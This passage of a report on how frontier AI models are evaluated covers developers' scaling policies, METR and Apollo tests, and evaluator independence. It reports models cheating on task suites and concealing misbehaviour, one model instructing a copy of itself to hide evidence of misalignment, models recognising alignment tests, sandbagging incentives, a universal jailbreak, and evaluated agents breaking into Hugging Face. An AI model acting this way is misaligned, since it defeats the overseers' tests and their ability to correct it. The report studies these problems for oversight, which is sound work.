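But the method is safe only if the last full test showed that the model was far enough below a dangerous level. If the model was just below it, its successor could cross that level after much less than a fourfold improvement, without triggering another full test. The 2023 policy had called for a sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic's review in 2024 found that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. Anthropic replaced the fixed buffer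 with informal forecasts of how much better models would do by the next full test. When a model was barely below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

In the comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to identify the main ways someone could use the model to cause harm, test for the skills the model would need and explain the results. It had to assume that attackers might steal the model or get round its safeguards, so it tested versions without the safety training that could hide an ability. It also had to consider what attackers could gain from fine-tuning, expert prompting and additional software. Anthropic aimed to finish the tests and reach a decision within about a month.

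Unlike the 2024 proposal, the policy also specified what would happen if the evidence was inconclusive. If Anthropic could not show that the model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it, apply stronger safeguards and test whether the model needed even stronger ones. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated that it might be unable to rule out the risk for a long time, even though models were not demonstrably close to a threshold.

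Anthropic ran both assessments. Its chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body. Anthropic would take account of outside evaluations "when available" but did not have to commission any. The closest real version of two-stage testing was thus an internal screen followed by an internal in-depth test. A positive result could also be very expensive for the company. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

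Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has had no section on capability assessment since Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026. Four revisions between April and July did not restore the preliminary and comprehensive assessments. The July revision, version 3.4, was still the latest that Anthropic listed in early December 2026.

The new policy relies on Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), each report covers every publicly deployed model, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic must describe its evaluations and other evidence for each model covered. It can't leave a model out because it did well on a quick test, so in this respect the policy is closer to full assessment by default.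 However, the policy gives much less detail than the old one about what a full assessment must contain.

Between reports, Anthropic's policy still has a trigger similar to the old one. If Anthropic releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks. If it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it must do the same within 30 days. The policy gives no figure for either judgement, whereas the 2025 version had the fourfold increase and the six-month limit. This makes it harder for outsiders to show that Anthropic has ignored its own trigger.

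Anthropic says it took the looser approach because it cannot specify in detail, in advance, which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In 2024, it had already stopped specifying its evaluations ahead of time because its most accurate tests kept changing. If Anthropic is right, the 2024 proposal has a serious problem, because someone has to set an automated screen's tests and alarm level beforehand. A company can update its screen as often as it likes, but then an outsider has to check that it did so to improve the screen and not to get a model through.

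The new policy gives outsiders a larger role, which also depends on triggers. Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information needed to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the omissions are significant. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review in other cases, which makes the trigger less dependent on management. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. Honest screening would need roughly this kind of check, although it doesn't cover whether the company's conclusions about risk are correct.

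### Other light checks before full ones

OpenAI arrived at a similar pairing for a different reason. When it updated its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, it explained that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It had therefore built a growing set of automated evaluations that could keep up, while continuing expert-led "deep dives". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, describes the automated evaluations as cheap and the deep dives as rigorous but less frequent. Using experts sparingly makes sense for a company that updates its models constantly, but it leaves more time for a model to change between thorough tests.

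In 2026 an early warning at OpenAI led to a fuller assessment. In August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI gathered more evidence and ran additional evaluations, then announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level.

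The Astra case shows that a developer can act on an early warning even when the result is unwelcome. It provides no evidence about false negatives, because there would have been no announcement if the early evidence had wrongly cleared a model. The framework may not last in this form, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising it.

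Screening suits models behind the frontier better, because fewer of them are likely to be dangerous. This is like the version of the invented example with 10 dangerous pairs, in which the screen saved most of the expert work and missed few dangers. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers of such models. It starts with preliminary, low-cost evaluations and has separate measures for models that reach the frontier. But a developer that is catching up quickly should not rely on the screen for long.

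The same approach works even better for monitoring how people use a model, because there is a huge amount of material and very little of it is dangerous. In 2024 Anthropic described a possible system in which a small, cheap model would scan content and pass anything suspicious to a more capable one. Suppose that 100 conversations in a million are dangerous, and that the small model detects 95 per cent of them and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the rest. It would pass on about 10,100 conversations, which would cut the larger model's work by about 99 per cent. Screening frontier models could not save that much work, because there are only a few of them each year.

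For frontier models, Anthropic's chief executive now proposes something closer to thorough testing by default. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in the companies. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), developers would have to complete a risk assessment every time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would carry out mandatory tests. In Stanton's summary, these duties apply to frontier models in general, with no quick screen to exempt some of them. The plan would settle who runs the thorough test, which Anthropic left open in 2024, but it drops the screen that was meant to save experts' time.

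## What is tested, and how reliable are the tests?

Anthropic's chief executive wants compulsory tests in four areas: biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research. Anthropic's 2024 list would have put the first two under national security. It also included election integrity and discrimination, which the newer list omits. Loss of control and automated AI research could cause harm even if nobody intends to misuse a model.

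Developers still test for the older harms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results on election integrity, political even-handedness, child safety and mental health. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 even though it scored slightly lower than Opus 5 on election integrity, within the margin of error, and did worse in longer conversations about surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic also scores how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign, so it now treats political manipulation as something a model might carry out as well as discuss. Outside testers pay more attention to the other four areas because a single failure in any of them could be catastrophic.

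### What testers measure in each area

The cheapest test for biological weapons is a set of questions, such as SecureBio's virology test, on which testers compare a model with human experts. Question sets measure knowledge, but not whether an untrained person could use the answers to make a working pathogen. A trial with novices comes closer to measuring that. Testers randomly divide people without laboratory experience into two groups, give only one group the model, and compare how far each group gets with a harmless substitute for the dangerous work. The difference is called uplift. These trials are slow and expensive, and a small one can easily miss a moderate effect.

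Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 for models that can help make known weapons, and CB-2 for models that can help make new ones. It treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 and released it with extra biological safeguards. Anthropic ruled out CB-2 largely by comparing Opus 5.5 with Claude Mythos 5.1. The two models differed only modestly, and Opus 5.5 shared several of the weaknesses that had led Anthropic to rule out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic, these weaknesses limit how far the model can substitute for scarce human experts. Such substitution is a sensible concern, but no single score measures it, and if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.1, it is probably wrong about Opus 5.5 too.

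Cyberattack skills are easier to test realistically, because testers can let a model attack a simulated network and see whether it gets in. The result is alarming if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI placed Astra at its "Critical" level for roughly this reason. Anthropic reports no sign that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive capabilities.

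Testers also attack the safeguards. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that experts at UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, meaning one attack pattern that gets round the safeguards on many different requests. It worked across the malicious cyber requests that OpenAI had supplied, including when the model was carrying out multi-step tasks. A universal jailbreak is more alarming than a single bad answer because an attacker can reuse it. Anthropic says it has found no jailbreak of critical severity in Opus 5.5, but how reassuring that is depends on how thoroughly people searched.

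Apollo Research defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer control an AI system or its effects. Testers can't stage that scenario, so they check whether a model could do serious harm, whether it would try, and whether its developer would catch it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes an automated audit that tests whether the model would try, using thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic recently added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, and acknowledges that the audit still has limits. Opus 5.5 got the best scores of any model so far.

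It is hard to know what a good score on such an audit means. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on the companies' alignment tests. Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face incident, thinks the companies' claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. Catching a model sabotaging its developer would be alarming, but nobody has agreed on what result would show that a model is safe in this respect.

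Automated AI research matters partly because it could lead to loss of control if misaligned systems build their more capable successors. It could also speed up the other dangers. One of METR's tests is a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model faster. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a newsletter, reports that human entrants have found speed-ups of roughly one per cent at an estimated cost of $2,500 each. With up to $10,000 of computing each, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved improvements of 1 to 1.5 per cent. METR also tests open-ended research and the ability to assess conceptual arguments, which can't be scored by time.

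Uplift trials work here as well. METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level reached in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Using one fixed task makes the groups comparable, but a single program is a narrow sample of research. Because both groups had a model, the pilot doesn't show how much either model helps a researcher compared with working without AI.

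Anthropic treats a sustained doubling of its pace of development as alarming if it can attribute the doubling to AI. In September 2026 it said that its internal measures did not show such a doubling, and that Opus 5.5 was still far from substituting for its research scientists and engineers. Testing the model alone is not enough to check the claim about pace, because a company's pace of research also depends on its staff, its computing power and how it uses its models.

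### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much judgement can be needed to draw a conclusion from a test. METR assessed whether the model could fully automate AI research and whether it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning. It also supplied updated answers to a questionnaire and a guide to setting up its coding agent, Codex. METR does not say how long testing lasted.

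The main test was the standard suite of software tasks that METR uses to estimate a model's time horizon. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. It notes that the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

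METR's usual method, which counts cheating as failure, gave the lowest of its three estimates, 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the attempts where the model cheated raised the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because these exclusions left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The highest estimate, which counts cheating as success, is well outside the range where METR considers its task suite reliable.

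None of the three ways to score cheating attempts is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure may understate its ability. If the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve, leaving those attempts out will make it look better than it is. Other models have the same problem. When METR tested GPT-5.4, human review of cheating reduced a first estimate of about 13 hours to about 6, according to OpenAI's playbook.

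METR therefore relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the Critical threshold. That may well be correct, but METR's own measurement could not support it. METR had no robust way to detect errors in OpenAI's scores or a break from the trend.

METR focused on what the model could do because it considered ability the more important limit on catastrophic risk from current models. It also noticed that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI disclosed internal incidents too, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR was somewhat reassured because the bad behaviour was fairly overt and OpenAI had caught and shared it, so it thought OpenAI would probably catch worse tendencies too.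 METR adds that training the model against its visible reasoning would have given it a reason to hide its intentions, and that OpenAI did not do this.

METR says it could become more concerned if a later model shows much less misbehaviour. The model may be better behaved, or it may have learned to avoid detection, and METR says a traditional test before release cannot distinguish between the two. METR also warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

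### What makes a test valid

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook bases the design of a test on the claim the test is meant to support. Testers may want to know the most a model can do, how it compares with other models, or whether its safeguards withstand attack. Each question calls for a different harness, OpenAI's word for the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and lets it retry when something fails.

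To measure the most a model can do, testers should give it the best tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. A fair comparison between models instead requires the same tasks, scoring and budget for each. METR's time horizon is designed for this kind of comparison. When METR enlarged its set of tasks and changed its testing software, it reran models under the new setup to keep the scores comparable. However, a standard harness can understate the ability of a model that needs a different setup. On long cyber tasks, for example, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness condensed earlier work so that the model kept the relevant information.

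The token budget can affect results as much as the tools do. UK AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on its simulated networks by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI recommends that testers call such a result a lower bound, and suggests that they also report the expected cost of one success. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at the corporate network, using up to 100 million tokens each time, or at most about 330 million tokens per success. A 30 per cent success rate is therefore little protection against an attacker who can afford that many tokens.

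Safeguard testers should imitate the strongest credible attacker within a stated budget. UK AISI's team used Codex to build custom software that applied its jailbreak automatically and kept applying it after the model had blocked a request. A team that only typed prompts by hand might have concluded that the safeguards were stronger than they were. But the budget has to match the attacker's resources, because a test with unlimited effort may break almost any safeguard and reveals little about what an ordinary criminal could do.

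More realistic tests can also be more dangerous, including to people outside the company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an evaluation. Testers therefore have to contain a capable model while they measure it.

Even a well-run test can't support a claim it wasn't designed to test. In the system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic says that findings from external testing were consistent with its judgement about automated research. METR (2026) asked in its preliminary evaluation whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It said the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies and did not assess the model's alignment. The phrase "consistent with" is therefore accurate, but a reader could easily think METR had confirmed Anthropic's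 judgement.

The playbook is advice from OpenAI, which has a stake in how its models are tested, although much of the advice goes against the company's immediate interest. Stronger elicitation makes models look more dangerous, which may delay a release. The playbook is less useful on loss of control, because OpenAI explicitly leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment. A harness that lets a model work for longer may also change what kinds of misbehaviour it shows, so the advice for measuring ability doesn't directly apply to testing for misalignment.

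### What goes wrong in practice

The playbook lists several problems that can distort a score. A model may exploit a shortcut in the scoring, which makes it look more capable than it is, or refuse the task, which makes it look less capable. It may have seen the answers in training, or may find them online during the test. Tasks can also be broken, for instance because a file is missing or the official answer is wrong, and OpenAI considers this common enough to check for routinely. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. Reviewers have to read samples of what the model did, which takes time.

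Many tests are now too easy for the best models, a problem that is harder to fix by careful checking. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but did not get one. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before, though it still sometimes misread subtle instructions. METR judged that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. A test that is too easy cannot show that a model's abilities are limited enough for it to be safe, although it can still show that one model is at least as good as another.

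Harder tests exist, but they are difficult to score. In a November METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

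Those results are more informative than another near-perfect score because they show something that current models do badly. They also suggest that progress on tasks with checkable answers may overstate progress on research as a whole. But such tests depend on the taste of a few experts, who may disagree and who cost far more than an automatic scorer, so a developer could not easily run them every week.

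Outside testers often have little time. METR had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 and used five tasks. It had the same amount of time for Mythos 5.1, and based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, with its own tests as a supplement (METR, 2026). Ten days is enough to notice a large jump in ability if the tests are ready, but probably not enough to build a new test when the old ones turn out to be too easy, as happened with Mythos 5. METR said it would need more time, evaluations and information to reach a more confident view of that model.

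A test also covers the model only as it was on a particular date. METR (2026) published its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but its observations dated from 23 September and were of a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". METR found a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. If Anthropic trained the model further after that snapshot, these findings would not cover the changes.

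The hardest problem is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research created a situation in which GPT-5.5 understood that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. This gave the model a possible reason to underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. GPT-5.5 did not sandbag. OpenAI reports that it scored 100 per cent on both versions of a question-and-answer test and 99.6 per cent on another task. But in 52 per cent of the samples with that incentive, and in none of the comparison samples, Apollo found at least moderate signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected its alignment was being tested.

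The scores show that GPT-5.5 did not sandbag in these tests. They are weaker evidence of what it would do if it thought the stakes were real, because a model that suspects an alignment test may behave well for that reason. Apollo could see this suspicion only because it could read the model's reasoning, and models do not always write such thoughts down. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that the model could often tell tests from real use even when it did not say so. He predicts that later models will get better at this and mention it less, although he agrees with Anthropic that it was not yet distorting the results much.

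There is good evidence that models recognise some tests, but less evidence that they have changed their behaviour enough to make the published results wrong. This is only weak reassurance, because successful deception would leave little trace in the scores. Counting how often a model mentions being tested doesn't help much either, since a model that is deceiving testers may not mention it. Testers can make scenarios more realistic, compare them with records of real use, or, if they have white-box access, examine the model's internal workings.

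### Why METR now assesses whole companies

These problems help to explain why METR no longer looks only at single models. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes an effort, inspired by its evaluation of GPT-5, to extend risk assessment across the industry, but the evaluations listed in the report are still of single models. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* now proposes to examine a developer's internal incidents and whether its training may be suppressing signs of worse misalignment. METR would also investigate whether AI agents working inside the company could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is accelerating the company's research.

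Testing through a programming interface cannot answer most of this. A model's ability to escape detection depends on who is watching it and with what tools. A company may also run several models together, including some it never releases. A short test of one finished model will miss that, even if the testers choose their tasks well.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied the company itself. A small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, more than five times as long as it had access to Opus 5.5, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team reviewed computing power, staffing, employee surveys and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace,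 and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup.

The estimate is much less precise than "twice" suggests. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If that means 80 per cent of the added speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. That is slightly below the doubling that Anthropic treats as alarming, but the true figure could be much higher or lower. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, a weakness the assessment shares with the model tests it was meant to improve on.

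Looking at the whole company produced a better answer than a ten-day test could have, but outsiders find it harder to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Cotra argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge the quality of the investigation. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where they are relying on METR's judgement.

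## Which companies, non-profits and universities test models, and how independent are they?

Readers can rarely check the evidence behind an outside assessment, so they need to know who the assessors are and whom they depend on. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described a field with only a few specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. They mostly tested models rather than whole companies, and the few developers that took part did so voluntarily. The field has since grown. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outsiders, amid doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence.

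### The evaluators and who pays them

METR measures how well models work autonomously, and has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It is funded mainly by donations from supporters including foundations, individuals and UK AISI, and earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier companies, but it accepts a significant number of free tokens from developers. An evaluator that had to buy its tokens would probably run fewer tests.

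METR lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. It wrote 12 of them in partnership with the model's developer, either OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover Chinese models, which METR tested without the developers' involvement.

Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models scheme, that is, secretly work against the people in charge of them. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. The argument is good, but Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to gain if developers agree.

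Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for studying AI behaviour, has looser funding rules than METR. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows it to take money from AI developers and their employees, including payment for evaluations, if it discloses this. In 2025 it received 32 per cent of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. By early November 2026 it had not done any paid evaluations. The policy bars funders from controlling what Transluce publishes, but staff might still hesitate to upset people who provide more than a third of its revenue.

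Specialists in biology and security have knowledge that general evaluators lack. SecureBio wrote the virology test that several developers use, and Irregular published its own assessment of GPT-5. Developers often pay for such work. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors direct payment, free use of its models or both, though some decline, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI says no payment depends on the results.

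OpenAI uses outsiders in three ways, including independent evaluations and methodology reviews. In an independent evaluation, an outside team applies its own methods and reaches its own conclusion. For GPT-5, such teams tested the model for scheming and assessed its ability to carry out long autonomous tasks, plan laboratory work and conduct offensive cyber operations. In a methodology review, outsiders check OpenAI's methods instead of repeating the work. OpenAI chose this for gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and retrain. OpenAI retrained the model itself to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Few organisations outside the big developers have the equipment to do this. Reviewers recommended improvements over several weeks, and OpenAI published which ones it adopted and why it rejected the rest.

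OpenAI also asks individual experts to try a model on problems from their own field. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, biologists wrote their own scenarios, ran them on a version that does not refuse harmful requests, and rated how much that version would help a novice. This makes good use of scarce expertise but gives the experts little independence, because OpenAI collects their answers and decides what to conclude from them.

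Large consultancies have also entered the field. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Accenture has far more staff than any non-profit evaluator and knows how businesses use AI. It also earns money by helping clients deploy AI, which gives it a commercial reason to stay on good terms with a leading developer.

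Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that independent evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Faculty meets these criteria depends on how much of its evaluation income comes from Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

University researchers play a smaller part in testing before release, and Brundage and colleagues name no university group among their examples. Academics are better placed to study released models and replicate others' results. Their salaries do not depend on winning the next testing contract, though they may struggle to pay for computing. They can publish more freely on released models. One contract excerpt OpenAI has published exempts noncommercial research on generally available versions from confidentiality,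 but requires written approval to publish results from unreleased ones.

### How much testing outsiders do

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) links every evaluation in 75 public system cards from frontier developers to the organisation behind it, and each organisation to its funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 per cent were internal. The other 166 or so were external, roughly two per system card.

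The same few outside evaluators appear in different developers' model cards, and sometimes a developer funds an evaluator it uses. Evaluators' funding comes largely from a small set of philanthropies, companies and governments. Researchers found that this funding was significantly more concentrated than chance alone would produce.

Evaluators can be expected to share funders more often than chance would predict, because a foundation that cares about AI risk will naturally support several of them. The greater concern is that if one large funder changes its priorities, several evaluators may have to shrink at once. Evaluators with the same funders may also share the same blind spots. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows how much a single donor can give. Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures AI progress, received $8.5 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October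 2026.

The mapping can include only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it misses donors who give privately. It also starts from system cards, so it leaves out tests that developers did not cite, such as METR's work on Chinese models. A short question set and two weeks of expert testing may each count as one evaluation, so the 68 per cent figure does not measure the developers' share of the effort or of the useful evidence. The study is good evidence that outside testing is thin and depends on few funders, but it does not show that the funding has changed any result.

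### Who can edit or block a report

OpenAI's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications. It says it does this to protect confidential information and check facts. But the contract excerpts it has published require its written approval before publication and do not limit its reasons for refusing. They also make the tester's own work and the terms of the agreement confidential. In one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

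OpenAI seems to have used this power lightly with METR in 2025. Sato, a METR staff member, listed what METR had redacted from its GPT-5 report: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. In its review of the gpt-oss tests, METR (2025) removed a reference to an earlier draft of OpenAI's paper because OpenAI considered drafts confidential. METR says its conclusions did not change in either case. Readers of the gpt-oss review still lost some information, since METR had used the draft to discuss how OpenAI responded to its advice to define danger thresholds clearly.

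METR later obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. It wrote a private report for each of four developers. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control, according to METR's account in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR says this gave it more editorial independence than outside evaluators had in earlier projects.

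In October, six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the six can publish their conclusions without a company veto. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. In return, METR may tell readers that Anthropic required redactions and whether any finding depends heavily on the missing material.

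A review from the same month was done under the older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments. Yet Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November assessment, which was done under the better terms.

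The November assessment drew on far more internal information than the October review, which used only Anthropic's internal risk report, so there was much more to keep secret. Few evaluators have had this problem. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most have never had access to a developer's live internal systems. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of independence. It matters more whether evaluators can publish a conclusion the company dislikes and tell readers what is missing.

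A veto can also have an effect without being used, because an evaluator who knows that the company can stop publication may soften a criticism in advance. If a company does block a report, the public may never hear of it. METR's record of unchanged conclusions is reassuring about the published reports, but it can't rule out either problem.

### What could bias an evaluator

Developers decide whether most outside tests before release happen. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 25 per cent for having third parties replicate its evaluations. In the framework, OpenAI promised to work with outside evaluators only if it decided that a release warranted deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". A developer might not invite back an evaluator that annoys it.

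Companies can also give less access than they promised. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic by giving embedded evaluators employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors and thinks OpenAI chose them well, but argues that the agreements fall short of the pledge. The evaluators could do little about the shortfall except turn down useful work.

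Job prospects are another source of pressure, because evaluators and developers want the same rare skills and developers can usually pay much more. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard, AEF-1, for covering only evaluation staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. It doesn't cover someone who left the developer last month or has a job offer from it.

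Bak-Coleman found that one member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026 was in talks with the company about a job. Bak-Coleman also found that a coauthor of a Transluce report evaluating GPT-4o had previously consulted for OpenAI and contributed to that model's system card. The source cited for the job talks is METR's own disclosures, which went further than the question required. These cases show that the standard has gaps, but not that anyone changed a finding.

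The standard bars developers from controlling their own evaluators, but if a competitor owns a stake in the evaluator, it only requires disclosure. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds the stake, it could gain from a harsh report on OpenAI, but it could also gain if Goodfire earned a reputation for fairness.

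*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, an earlier post by Bak-Coleman (2026), objects to the structure of the whole field. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. Many of these charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources and has spent heavily on AI risk. Bak-Coleman asks whether people would trust an environmental watchdog funded by a charity with similar ties to oil companies.

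The oil comparison is only partly fair. Charities that fund work on AI risk usually do so because they think AI is dangerous, whereas an oil company's charity would have no reason to call oil dangerous. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism. The same funding may therefore lead some people to suspect evaluators of being too friendly to the industry and others to suspect them of being too eager to find danger. Neither suspicion proves bias, but appearances matter under METR's own conflict policy, where the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

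Leicht worries more about alarming results than reassuring ones in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was new. The finding that a new model can do something frightening attracts attention, and the headline is almost as good if the model does it in 1 per cent of attempts as in half of them. Developers may not mind, because evidence that a model is dangerous is also evidence that it is powerful. According to Leicht, these incentives steer evaluators towards testing what a model can do under unusual conditions and away from testing what it tends to do.

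Leicht also points out that many evaluators share funders with the groups that lobby for compulsory evaluations, so opponents can accuse those groups of trying to create work for their friends. He offers more argument than data, and METR's 2026 reports fit his theory poorly, since their headline conclusions on GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5 were fairly calm. The incentive he describes is still real, but it may affect which tests evaluators choose more than how they report the results.

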